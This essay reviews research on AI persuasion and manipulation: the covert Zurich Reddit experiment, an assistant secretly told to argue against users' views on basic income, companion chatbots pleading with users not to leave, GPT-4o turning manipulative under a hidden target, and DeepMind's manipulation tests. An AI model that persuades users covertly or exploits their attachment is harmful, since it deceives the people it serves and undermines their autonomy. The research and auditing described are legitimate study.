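An interview in Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, lists the conditions under which researchers may go ahead without consent: the risk must be low, no other method must be available, and the knowledge must be worth it. Afterwards, they must explain the study to the participants and let them withdraw their data. Research in a community also needs the agreement of whoever runs it. The Zurich team could reasonably argue that no other method would work, because people may react differently when they know they are arguing with a machine. But that doesn't explain why the team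 didn't ask the moderators, who had helped other researchers before. The moderators contrasted the study with one by OpenAI, which had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum without involving the forum's users.

The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal and saw no reason to block publication. In 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers*, a spokesperson said the ethics committee had warned the team that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. The researchers decided not to publish.

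### If AI is so persuasive, where are the effects?

AI's influence is much harder to find outside r/ChangeMyView, where people ask others to change their minds. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) judges that AI is more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional. Linch accepts that AI beats experts in controlled experiments, but gives more weight to how little influence it seems to have outside them.

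The two findings are compatible because Linch's definition of persuasion includes holding attention, building relationships, deceiving people and spreading new ideologies, as well as winning arguments. An AI can be better than a canvasser at the conversation but worse at the whole job, because a canvasser also has to get someone to open the door, which the experiments didn't test because participants were paid to talk.

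Linch also takes the Zurich experiment more seriously because it was unethical. People who use AI to manipulate others for harmful ends won't follow a university's rules, so an experiment that follows those rules may underestimate what AI can do.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes the sceptical case more strongly. Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet they lost badly, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign used a chatbot to text voters, and 1.7% of them replied. Of those, 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters texted.

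The election result is weak evidence, because many other things affect how people vote. AI advertisements could have gained the Republicans a point and still left them worse off than the polls predicted. An AI-made campaign advertisement also isn't much like a conversation. The text messages are a better comparison, but they mostly failed because people ignored them, so they don't show that the chatbot was bad at persuading the few who answered.

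Tadepalli also points to covert propaganda from Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, published in 2024, described five of them. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But we can learn little from these operations about those nobody has caught, or about what newer models could do.

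Simon expects getting people's attention to remain the main obstacle, and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that reaching and persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. This would save a campaign a good deal of money, but it wouldn't transform politics.

Getting people's attention is less of a problem for a company whose chatbot they already open every day. Such a company could influence its users without buying advertisements or canvassing door to door.

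### Eight weeks with a familiar chatbot

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an AI assistant with features similar to ChatGPT's and paid American voters to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary version, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

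The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The hidden persuader's main problem was a lack of opportunities. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had picked a topic close to everyday worries about money and work and later added economic news and suggested questions to the app.

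Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect. The secret instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing mention is probably a weak form of persuasion. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a hidden conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

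Trust in the assistant made no clear difference to the effect, which was 0.060 standard deviations among people who had trusted it before the persuasion began and 0.021 among the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The secret instructions also had a downside for the company, because people in that group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

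This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a familiar chatbot could quietly change its users' politics. It is much weaker evidence about companions, because people used the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts and had little reason to grow fond of it. A companion trying to influence a user's personal life would also have far more opportunities. Basic income seldom comes up by chance, but a lonely user may talk every evening about whether to call a friend, and a companion could discourage the call each time.

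People can become attached to these systems. De Freitas and colleagues note that when Replika removed its erotic role-play, users reported reactions similar to grief. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a later paper in which De Freitas uses attachment research to explain such bonds and, in the title, describes companions as targets of caregiving as well as attachment. If users feel responsible for a companion, a plea not to leave might work much better after a year of use than after 15 minutes, when guilt had no effect.

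No study here has tested that, and a good test would be hard to run ethically, since it would mean manipulating people who are already attached. Researchers could instead follow existing users over time and compare apps that use such pleas with apps that don't.

### Testing for ability and willingness

Some AI developers now test their models for manipulation before release. Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", a threshold above which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Under the current definition in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of its interactions with people. The change must also reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on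 a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

The threshold depends on a model's ability to change people's behaviour, whether through emotional insight, false claims or persistence. Google DeepMind classes manipulation as a misuse risk, so a model could reach the threshold without ever manipulating anyone on its own. A model that constantly flattered its users with little effect would not reach it. The framework lists a model's propensities as a factor in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable for misalignment risks, but not for misuse risks such as manipulation.

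King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes nine studies by the company with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. People discussed subjects such as investments and dietary supplements with an AI. The researchers measured the AI's *efficacy*, or ability to manipulate, by recording whether people's beliefs and choices changed. They measured its *propensity* to manipulate by counting manipulative tactics in the conversations, both when the AI was explicitly told to be manipulative and when it wasn't.

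The models used the most manipulative tactics when told to. They were least effective on health. Success on one topic didn't predict success on another, so a developer can't test a model on investments and assume the result applies to elections. This is some evidence against treating manipulation as one general skill, though people may also hold firmer views on some topics than on others.

King says the company used these tests on Gemini 3 Pro, but doesn't say whether that model reached the threshold. The company plans to study sound, images and video next, which will matter for emotional manipulation because people show so much feeling in their faces and voices.

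Counting manipulative tactics is an imperfect way to measure danger. In the companion-app study, pleading with people not to leave looked far more manipulative than hinting that there was one more thing to say, but the hint kept people for more than twice as long. King notes that some tactics may be more likely than others to cause harm, and that this needs more research. Neither counting tactics nor measuring their effects shows whether a model understood the person it was talking to.

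*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) evaluates only whether leading models try to persuade people on harmful topics. This is useful because a refusal protects people however persuasive the model might have been. But a model's willingness to try can change quickly. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, GPT-4o became manipulative once it had a hidden target and a points system, so good behaviour in one test is a poor guide to how a model will behave for a company that gives it different instructions.

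Outsiders can check finished products for this. De Freitas and colleagues did so by saying goodbye to chatbots 1,200 times. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors repeatedly send chatbots the same questions and watch for answers that become more political. A company can hide a chatbot's instructions, but any attempt to persuade users has to appear in what the chatbot says to them. A companion that adapts to each person over several months would be harder to audit, because the auditor would need to build the same kind of relationship with it.
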